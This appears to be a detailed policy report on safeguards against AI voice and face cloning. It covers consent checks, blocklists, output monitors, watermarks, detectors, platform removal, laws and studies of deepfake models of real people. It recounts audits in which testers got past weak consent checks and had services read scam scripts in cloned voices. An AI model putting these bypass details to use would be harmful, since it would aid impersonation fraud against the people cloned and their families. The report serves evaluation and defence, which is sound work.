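Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that the user's word is the only safeguard against misuse of instant clones made with Alania-2, the Turkish system described earlier. According to xAI's *Custom Voices*, users can upload a clip and start using the cloned voice immediately. The company may ask for consent elsewhere, for example in its web console. It offers the feature only in the United States and excludes Illinois, probably because of that state's biometric privacy law.

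A consent check also gives the company a clean recording of the speaker. Gradient Flow notes that some voice-cloning companies reserve the right to train on customers' voice data or share it with others. Alania-2's operators delete uploaded recordings seven days after training and never store the embeddings they use to compare voices.

### Two audits of consent checks

In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, tried to clone an employee's voice on six services using existing audio. IT Brew (2025) reports that four of them (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) only required users to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice.

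The other two services, Resemble AI and Descript, did slightly better. Resemble AI asked for a live recording, but its system could not tell live speech from a played recording, according to NBC Miami. Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement, which NBC Miami describes as hard to fake without a clone from another service. Even a service with a good check therefore depends partly on how careful its competitors are. It could reduce that dependence by running a synthetic speech detector on the consent recording.

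Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reports that four companies failed to take basic steps, while NBC Miami counts five with safeguards that were easy to bypass. The counts differ because of how they treat Resemble AI. The test used one person's voice, so it shows that the checks can fail but not how often impersonators get past them. Some services may have changed since the test. ElevenLabs already had a stricter check for its higher-quality "professional" clones that required the user to read a text aloud.

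Speechify changed its procedure, but apparently to little effect. By July 2026, it asked users to read a script as well as tick a box, but the Consumer Federation of America's testers found that it didn't check whether the recording contained the script or do anything else to confirm consent. The testers cloned the voices of Biden and a private individual.

The federation is an advocacy group making a legal case against one company, and its complaint doesn't include the number of successful and failed attempts. However, a few successes are enough to show that a check doesn't work, and anyone with an account could repeat the test.

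### Sora's permissions for faces

OpenAI tried a different approach to consent with Sora, a social app for AI-generated videos that it launched in autumn 2025. iAfrica reports that users could scan their own faces, generate videos of themselves, and choose to let others use their likeness. OpenAI called these likenesses "cameos", then renamed them "characters" after a company named Cameo won a court case over the name.

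This kind of permission list avoids the main problem with an opt-out register, because people who have never heard of the app don't need to do anything. Nobody can use a person's likeness through the feature until that person enrols. But the list covers only likenesses that users request through the feature. If Teller never enrolled, the app would still need another way to recognise and refuse a written description of him.

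Sora did not last long enough to show how well its permissions worked over time. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app and website on 26 April and the developer service on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. The reasons appear mainly commercial. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a lot of computing power and that the company wanted to narrow its focus. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* puts the cost at an estimated $1 million a day, with daily users down from about a million to fewer than 500,000.

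AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the alarm that the Sora app caused over deepfakes in Hollywood and elsewhere. Civil society groups criticised OpenAI for closing the app without offering redress to people its videos had harmed.

### Lists of protected people

In 2024, OpenAI recommended that any service offering voice cloning widely keep a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. ElevenLabs introduced such a list for leading political candidates the same year.

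In a test reported in AP's *Tests find AI tools readily create election lies*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate asked six popular voice-cloning tools to produce five false statements about elections in the voices of eight American and European politicians. The tools produced convincing clones in 193 of the 240 attempts, or 80%. A list of blocked voices that included those eight politicians would have been enough to address every case.

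A list that anyone can join is much harder to run. Suppose again that the recognition network wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons, but that a million people have registered. For someone who uploads their own voice, the service would get:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 false matches

The user would match about 100 strangers, so a service that refused every match would refuse almost everyone. To wrongly refuse only 1% of users, the service would need a network that makes at most about one false match in 100 million comparisons.

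Measured error rates give little reason to expect that. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* compared recordings with a list of about 1,100 Japanese voice actors. With a network built for English, a real recording of someone not on the list matched 3.9 of the actors on average, or about one in 280. At that rate, a list of a million would produce some 3,500 false matches per recording. With a network trained on Japanese voice actors, each clone of someone not on the list matched 0.17 to 0.25 actors on average, or roughly 150 to 230 in a million.

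Professional voice actors are harder to tell apart than the general public, so a register of ordinary people might work better. The study also used a lenient cut-off, and a stricter one missed many more clones of people on the list. When the study raised the cut-off until only about 1% of real recordings caused a false alarm, the English network recognised 14% of one system's clones, down from 68%, and the Japanese network recognised 57%, down from 82%.

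A list can also block voices that nobody cloned. The same study generated 60 voices from written descriptions, without recordings of a person. One network matched seven of them to an actor on the list and the other matched ten, but no voice was matched by both, so most of the matches were probably coincidences. This matters because OpenAI lets any developer create a voice from a description, without a consent recording. It forbids asking for the voice of a named person and warns that different users may get similar voices.

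With a million people registered, nearly every request would match someone. A service could respond to a match with a further check instead of a refusal, but it would then be checking nearly every user and might as well ask all of them for proof of consent. A good consent check would protect Penhale whether or not she had registered, and the company would not need to store her embedding, as it would for a register.

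Opt-out registers therefore make most sense as short lists of people who are often impersonated, used alongside a consent check. Longer lists may be practical for faces because good recognition networks make fewer false matches, but the number of false matches still grows with the length of the list.

### Named people and suspicious scripts

Image and video services can refuse prompts that contain a famous person's name, though alternative spellings can get past the filter. Most voice-cloning services work from a recording, so users don't need to enter a name that a filter could catch.

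ByteDance introduced restrictions after the Seedance 2.0 demonstrations, including a block on pictures with real faces in CapCut, its video editor. But it sells access to Seedance 2.0 through its cloud services and other companies, and *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that it was unclear whether the safeguards applied there too. If they don't, the block in CapCut offers little protection, because customers can use the same model elsewhere.

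A voice service can check the script as well as the voice. The Consumer Federation of America asked Speechify to read messages based on known scams, including a parcel company demanding a fee, a boss asking for gift cards and a grandchild needing bail money after a car accident. The service read them all in both ready-made and cloned voices.

A filter could catch scam scripts without knowing whose voice the user had cloned. It would sometimes flag legitimate scripts, such as a radio play that includes a scam call, and miss scams that had been reworded. It would also miss harmless-sounding sentences that mislead only because of who appears to be saying them.

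### Checking the output

Some services let users choose only from a few preset voices, but the underlying model may still be able to imitate other people. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o, which it released in 2024, it found rare cases in which the model unexpectedly began speaking in the user's voice.

To prevent voice cloning without consent, OpenAI uses a separate program that checks the audio as the model generates it. The program compares the speaker with the ready-made voice the user chose and stops the output if they don't match (Willison, 2024). In OpenAI's internal tests, it caught 100% of "meaningful" departures from the approved voice, though that figure depends on what the company counted as meaningful.

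This is much easier than checking a list of protected people. The program makes only one comparison, with a voice the company has plenty of recordings of. It doesn't need to identify the voice the model has drifted into, so it would stop an imitation of Penhale as readily as one of a president.

The output check can't do the same for a service that clones voices on request, because the cloned voice is the approved one. If the colleague got past the consent check with Penhale's greeting, the output check would pass speech that sounded like her.

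### Watermarks and provenance records

An audio watermark is a faint pattern in generated speech that matching software can detect. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), supported audio from the GPT-Live voice models has carried Google's SynthID watermark since 31 July 2026, and anyone can check a file with a public tool. ByteDance adds an invisible watermark to Seedance 2.0 videos. Saygili and colleagues write that Alania-2 labels every response as AI-generated but does not yet watermark the audio.

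Compression and editing can damage a watermark. Suppose that a simple watermark consists of 32 hidden bits, each 0 or 1, and that the software reports a match when at least 26 are correct. In a recording without the watermark, each bit is right half the time by chance, so about one such file in 3,700 would trigger a false alarm. For marked files, the result depends on how many bits the processing damages:

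| Chance that each bit is wrong | Marked files detected |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 30% | 11% |

Watermark detection remains reliable when a recording is lightly damaged, but drops quickly as the damage increases. A lower detection threshold would catch some of the damaged files that were missed, but would also flag more genuine recordings. Watermarks used in practice include error correction and repeat their pattern throughout a recording, which helps them survive ordinary compression and cutting. They are less likely to survive when software rebuilds the speech from scratch, because it may reproduce the words and the voice without the faint pattern.

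A claim that a watermark is "robust" means little without the type of processing tested, the share of marked files the software still detected afterward, and the false alarm rate.

A provenance record is signed information, attached to a file, about which program made the file and how it was edited. It can hold more detail than a watermark but is easier to lose, because a converted copy or a recording made from a speaker usually doesn't include it.

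Neither method would help Penhale's sister during a phone call, since she has no practical way to check the audio. They are more useful to a platform that scans uploads or an investigator who has a copy of the file. A watermark is good evidence that a particular company's model produced the audio, but its absence proves very little, because many models that people run themselves don't add one.

### Automated detectors

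Detectors look for traces of synthesis, so they don't need the developer to add anything. Michigan Public (2024) describes a test in which one detector caught most of the AI clips but also labelled more of the real voices as AI. It returned error messages for some other clips, and the accuracy figures applied only to English. ElevenLabs offered a detector for speech from its own service, and had previously said on its website that the tool also worked on other companies' speech.

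A detector can still work on compressed audio. In the study of Japanese voice actors, a simple classifier learned to separate real from synthetic speech using embeddings from a recognition network. With the English network, its average accuracy on the two kinds of speech was about 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy hardly changed when all the clips went through MP3 compression and lost their highest frequencies.

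That is reassuring about one common kind of processing, but the classifier was trained and tested on clips from the same seven cloning systems. A detector for calls or uploads must also handle newer systems, and Müller and Choong's warning applies to those.

An accuracy of 86% would also be far too low for automatic blocking. If a platform received 1,000 real recordings and ten clones, and the detector was right 86% of the time on both kinds, it would flag about 140 real recordings and eight or nine clones.

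### Removal after a complaint

YouTube, which Google owns, runs the most developed system for finding clones after they are published. The system searches for AI-generated videos that show an enrolled person's face, and that person can review the matches and request removal. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* compares the system to Content ID, the platform's tool for finding copyrighted material. YouTube began work on it in 2024 with Creative Artists Agency, a talent agency.

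Enrolling in YouTube's deepfake detection tool requires a good deal of personal data. When YouTube extended the tool to politicians and journalists in March 2026, they had to provide government identification and a video selfie, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). Android Authority reports that YouTube later opened it to celebrities and then to creators generally, with effectively no strict requirements for who counts as a creator.

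YouTube's likeness detection originally covered only faces. According to *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026), YouTube added voice recognition as an extra layer in September 2026 to make matches more accurate. Since its stated purpose is to improve matching, voice recognition may not find a cloned voice in a video that doesn't show the person's face. YouTube's help page says the company processes the audio in a creator's own videos and may later ask for a voice sample. Penhale has no videos, so she would presumably have to supply a sample.

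A person reviews each match before requesting removal, so a false match wastes some time but doesn't automatically delete a legitimate video. This makes a long list more workable here than in a system that blocks requests. YouTube also leaves up some videos that people complain about, because its rules allow parody and satire.

The effectiveness of YouTube's likeness detection system is hard to judge. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* reports that YouTube described the number of removals so far as "very small". That could mean that few enrolled people found harmful clones, that they tolerated most of what they found, or that the system missed many. To distinguish between these explanations, YouTube would need to publish the numbers of matches, requests and refusals, and test the system with clones that volunteers had agreed to upload.

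The search also covers only YouTube, so it can't find a clone in a phone call or a private message. By the time it finds a public video, people may already have watched and copied it.

### What the law requires

Some laws on cloning give people a right over their likeness, while others require companies to label synthetic material or remove certain kinds of it.

| Law | Main requirement | In force |
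|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Permission to publish or sell with a copy of someone's voice | 1 July 2024 |
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms must remove non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request | Criminal ban May 2025; removal duty May 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Developers must mark synthetic output; users must disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026, later for marking by some existing systems |

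Tennessee's law treats everyone's voice as their property, whether recorded or imitated by AI. *ELVIS Act Explained* (2026), a guide from Afterlife AI, a company that sells digital versions of people, says that a person can sue anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised copy or distributes a tool built to clone them. After death, the right passes to the estate for at least ten years, and for longer if the estate keeps using it. The singer Dolly Parton died in Nashville in August 2026, and the guide cites a Forbes analysis that called her estate the first real test of the law. An estate can give permission for a clone, but it can't pass a check that requires the speaker to read a sentence aloud.

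There is no general federal equivalent. The AI Downside's *If AI Clones Your Face or Voice, What Can You Actually Do?* (2026) counts eight states with laws on digital replicas and describes the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on the same subject. It concludes that ordinary people still have much weaker practical remedies than celebrities. The Take It Down Act is the clearest gain for ordinary people, but it covers only intimate images, so it wouldn't help with a fake voicemail or a video of Penhale endorsing an investment.

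General consumer law may also apply to cloning services. Consumer Reports argues that companies with minimal safeguards could already be violating it. The Consumer Federation of America argues in its complaint about Speechify that the company can't rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, because Speechify's own system generates the audio. If regulators and courts agreed, companies would take on much more legal risk by relying on a tick box to confirm consent.

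The EU requires developers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to make the output detectable as artificial in a machine-readable form, as far as this is technically feasible. People and organisations that publish deepfakes have to disclose that they are artificial, with lighter requirements for obviously artistic or satirical work. These rules should help platforms sort uploads, but they do not require the consent of the person imitated, and someone impersonating Penhale to deceive her sister is unlikely to disclose that the voice is fake.

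Denmark has taken the approach closest to a personal right. In 2025, its government proposed using copyright law to let people object to realistic digital imitations of their face or voice, with a planned start date of 31 March 2026. In August, The AI Downside still described Denmark as adding this protection.

Performers in Britain want something similar. The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026) reports that more than 80 of them, including Nicola Coughlan and Hugh Bonneville, backed a campaign in August to make voice ownership a legal right. Such a right would let Penhale sue whoever made the clone if she could identify them, which is much easier when a service has kept a record of its customers.

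## Field studies of downloadable models and reports of impersonation

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company checks for consent or keeps a record of what they make. Researchers can still study the models and pictures that users share, and victims report some frauds to the police. This evidence shows whom people clone and which tools they use, but not how common cloning is, because nobody knows how many clones stay private.

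### Models made to draw one person

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted models of real people on Civitai, a popular website for sharing fine-tuned image generators. It found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Four fifths of these models were LoRA files, small add-ons that let an existing generator draw a particular person.

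That averages about 430 downloads per model, but downloads are a poor measure of the number of fake pictures, because a user might never open the file or might make thousands of pictures with it.

To find out who the models depicted, the team read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face, all based on the Stable Diffusion or Flux families of image generators. The team left out models that few people had downloaded. About 2,080 were for drawing an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women.

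Many of the models seemed intended for making sexual pictures, though it is hard to say how many. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". At the time, Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its site but allowed models that could produce them, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags.

Many uploaders said they had trained their model on as few as 20 pictures of the person, while some of the most popular models used about 200. Neither number comes from a test of how many pictures are needed. Guidance on Civitai recommended 20 to 30 pictures for a Flux add-on, so many uploaders may have been following it. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any pictures, so they couldn't assess how good the likenesses were or whether 200 pictures worked better than 20.

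Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted the same site's models differently, using a label for models of a "person of interest". In January 2025, 33,804 add-ons had this label, 15% of all add-ons on Civitai. The two totals are close because they mostly cover the same models, so adding them together would count most of those models twice.

The second study also estimated how many different people the models depicted. It used three language models to identify each person from the file's name and tags, and kept only the cases where at least two gave the same name and country. This left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, and adult performers were the second largest among women.

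This method can only identify people with a public record. Teller would be on the list of 8,243, but a model of Penhale would be missing because no language model could identify her. Some of the people modeled on Civitai were not very famous either. Hawkins and colleagues found a "Celebrity" model of someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

### Civitai's ban and what followed

Civitai first restricted bounties, which were requests where users offered payment for a model or picture made to order. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 323 were for a real person, and 289 of those were for women. Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, but some were still on the site when the paper was written.

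Civitai was supposed to give requests involving real people a notice that limited them to non-sexual pictures and explained how the person could ask for removal. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests but only 58% of the sexual ones, though there were only 24 sexual requests.

Payment companies had more effect than the site's own rules. In spring 2025, under pressure from them, Civitai stopped users earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor dropped it anyway, with card payments due to stop on 23 May (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). That month Civitai banned all models of real people, citing the payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of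 Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 such models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. But it had first given uploaders a brief warning, and users organised to copy the models before they disappeared. The reporter used a list of deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic to find more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Most had generic names, so someone searching the site for their own name would not have found them.

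Later studies counted different things in different places:

| Source | Where | Period | Models of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Civitai | To December 2024 | 34,439 |
| Wagner and Cetinic | Civitai | To January 2025 | 33,804 |
| 404 Media | Hugging Face | After the May 2025 ban | Over 5,000 copies of deleted models |
| Cui and colleagues | Links posted on 4chan | January to March 2026 | 864, all sexual |
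| Wang and colleagues | Eight model-sharing sites | To May 2026 | 935 |

The method explains much of the apparent sharp drop in the last row. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched the eight sites for 99 terms drawn from their lists of prohibited content. That search could easily miss a model named only after an actress, while Civitai's tags would have included it. The researchers describe their totals as a lower bound.

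The same study shows that a ban on one site does little to remove copies elsewhere. An archive site lists models from Civitai and other places and publishes no content rules. Of the 8,318 models it listed that broke at least one major site's rules, 997 were no longer on Civitai but were still available through the archive. These figures cover all kinds of prohibited models, not just those of real people.

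Wang and colleagues also describe a sudden "migration" to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Copying seems a better description, because the number of new prohibited models on Civitai fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May. A few people copying files in bulk could have produced the jump at the archive.

The May ban clearly reduced the number of these models on the site that had hosted most of them, and probably made them harder for casual users to find, but it did not take them out of circulation. We don't know whether people now make fewer fakes. Finding out would require counting the pictures themselves in the same way before and after the ban.

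### Targets who are not famous

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied the pictures and videos instead of the models. Over six weeks in early 2026, they collected posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask others to make sexual fakes of particular people. They identified 24,105 such images and videos, 56% of which showed people who were not celebrities. Requests for fakes of non-celebrities outnumbered requests for fakes of celebrities by almost three to one.

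An earlier study had put the share of non-celebrities at 4.7%, and Cui and colleagues conclude that the targets have shifted. Some of the difference must come from where researchers looked, because the main marketplace in earlier research accepted only celebrities, while the 4chan board has no such rule. The celebrity-recognition software was also correct on only 88 of 100 test images and would presumably miss some people who are famous only within a small community.

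Users tended to use different tools for celebrities and non-celebrities, which is consistent with the different ways of producing their likenesses. They made 36% of the fully generated images of celebrities with SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion with many celebrity add-ons, but only 18% of those of other people. Almost all of the sexual add-ons for particular people that users shared on the board were of female celebrities. Without an add-on, users can generate a person's likeness from a single photo. They typically make videos this way, and 60% of the videos showed non-celebrities.

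Deleting add-ons therefore mainly helps famous women. It would not protect Penhale if a colleague used her staff photo as a reference, and tools for doing this are easy to find. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by a European watchdog in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman in response to a plain request. It reports that only 3% of tools had any moderation.

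Developers' release decisions seem to affect which models people misuse. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, removed sexual images from its training data, and filtered prompts and results. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download, with a filter that users could easily switch off. Modified versions of Stable Diffusion became common tools for making sexual fakes. Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make sexual fakes of particular people.

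The comparison can't show which precaution mattered most, because OpenAI took several at once. But the pattern has continued with video. Cui and colleagues attributed two thirds of the fake videos on 4chan to Wan, an open-weight generator. Wan's developers say they removed inappropriate material from its training data, but others later fine-tuned it on such material.

### Voice models that developers withheld or withdrew

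Voice cloning is harder to study in this way. Several leading open-weight models, including Qwen3-TTS, F5-TTS, XTTS-v2 and CosyVoice2, can clone a voice from a short recording, without a separate model file for each person. Researchers therefore have no equivalent of the models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai to count. Anyone running one of these speech models at home could clone Penhale without leaving a public trace.

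On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a model that can generate up to 90 minutes of speech with four different speakers. By 5 September it had tried to withdraw the model by removing the code, explaining that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" (Microsoft (2025)). In its statement, Microsoft did not describe the misuse or say whether it involved cloning a real person.

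Users made copies in the eleven days before Microsoft's withdrawal. A version of the larger model is available on Hugging Face, and its page, *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, includes a section on voice cloning. The withdrawal may have kept some casual users away, but it could not remove the copies already made.

Microsoft released a later, faster model without letting users add voices themselves. The model comes with ready-made voices as embeddings, partly "to mitigate deepfake risks", and anyone who wants a different voice has to contact the company. The French laboratory Kyutai similarly restricted a speech model it released in July 2025. The model can imitate a voice from a ten-second sample, but Kyutai did not release the component that converts a recording into the form the model needs. Users instead choose from a collection of voices, some donated.

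Withholding a component is more promising than withdrawing a whole model, because users never have copies of the component to share. Someone might still build a replacement, much as the Kandinsky team added voice cloning to its own video generator, but that would take far more effort than downloading a file.

Kyutai did not keep to this policy for all its models. Its Pocket TTS model is small enough to run on an ordinary computer processor, and Kyutai says users who run it themselves can clone a voice from "any audio sample". The earlier restriction therefore protects people only from cloning with the earlier model. One developer's restriction can do little to prevent cloning while others offer the same ability for free, though it does avoid adding another tool.

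### Three impersonation cases

One morning in May, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from a man who said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. Arshad (2026) reports in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* that the caller then played what sounded like her daughter crying and apologising, before cutting it off. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico, though her daughter had been at work the whole time.

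The article's only evidence for the AI clone in its headline is that Del Mastro recognised the voice. The caller may have used a clone, but could also have played a recording of a different woman. Crying distorts a voice, the clip was short, and a terrified mother who has just heard her daughter is in danger will expect to hear her. Police were still investigating, and the article does not say whether the caller had a recording of the daughter or, if so, how long it was.

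The evidence is better for a 2024 fraud against the engineering firm Arup. According to Hong Kong police, an employee paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) after a video call with people who looked and sounded like the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. He had at first suspected phishing, but was reassured when he recognised the others on the call, all of whom were fakes. Arshad does not report how much video or audio the criminals used.

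The case shows that a clone can deceive someone who knows the person it imitates, at least when several familiar people seem to confirm the same story. It can't show how much the quality of the likeness mattered, since the employee might also have obeyed a less convincing video because the instructions appeared to come from a senior manager.

The robocall in Joe Biden's voice is the clearest of the three cases. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a recorded message telling them not to vote in the state's presidential primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning it, and the Federal Communications Commission later fined him $6 million. The voice was undoubtedly synthetic, but Biden had been making public speeches for half a century, so the call is not evidence that a few seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice. It also doesn't show how many people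 stayed home because of the message.

These cases became well known because they involved a frightening story, a huge sum or a president, so they are unlikely to be typical. Clones that fail to convince anyone rarely make the news, so news reports can't show how often the method works.

### What the loss figures include

Arshad cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which estimates that 15 million American adults lost a total of about $68 billion to scams in 2025. Victims said AI or a deepfake was involved in 12% of the scams. The totals are not official counts of reported crimes, and no full-year figure for 2026 exists yet.

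Taking 12% of $68 billion, or about $8 billion, would not give a reliable estimate of what voice cloning cost Americans. AI-related scams may involve larger or smaller losses than other scams, and the 12% includes any use of AI the victims noticed, such as a fake picture or a message written by a chatbot.

The 12% also depends on what victims believed. Arshad points out that some don't realise a scammer used AI, which would make the figure too low. It could also be too high, because listeners in experiments often mistake real recordings for synthetic ones, and someone who has read about voice cloning may assume a convincing caller used it. Without recordings of the calls, nobody can tell which error is larger.

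### The three-second claim

News reports about these scams often say that criminals need only three seconds of someone's voice. Arshad's article repeats the claim and links it to tests by McAfee, a company that sells security software. In those tests, a three-second clip was enough to make a clone with an "85% match" to the original speaker.

An 85% match is hard to interpret without knowing how McAfee measured it and what two real recordings of the same person would score. The test measured how closely a clone resembled the original voice, not whether it persuaded anyone to send money.

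The claim is plausible as a statement about the technology, at least when the recording is clean. Public videos often contain much more than three seconds of a person's voice.

None of the three cases confirms that the claim holds in actual fraud. Almost unlimited recordings of Biden's voice were available, and the published account cited here does not include the amount of material used for the Arup call. The person who called Del Mastro may have used three seconds of her daughter's speech, several minutes, or none at all. Investigators could find out how much speech a scammer used if they recovered the reference clip from the scammer's computer or, if the scammer had used a commercial service, from that company's records.
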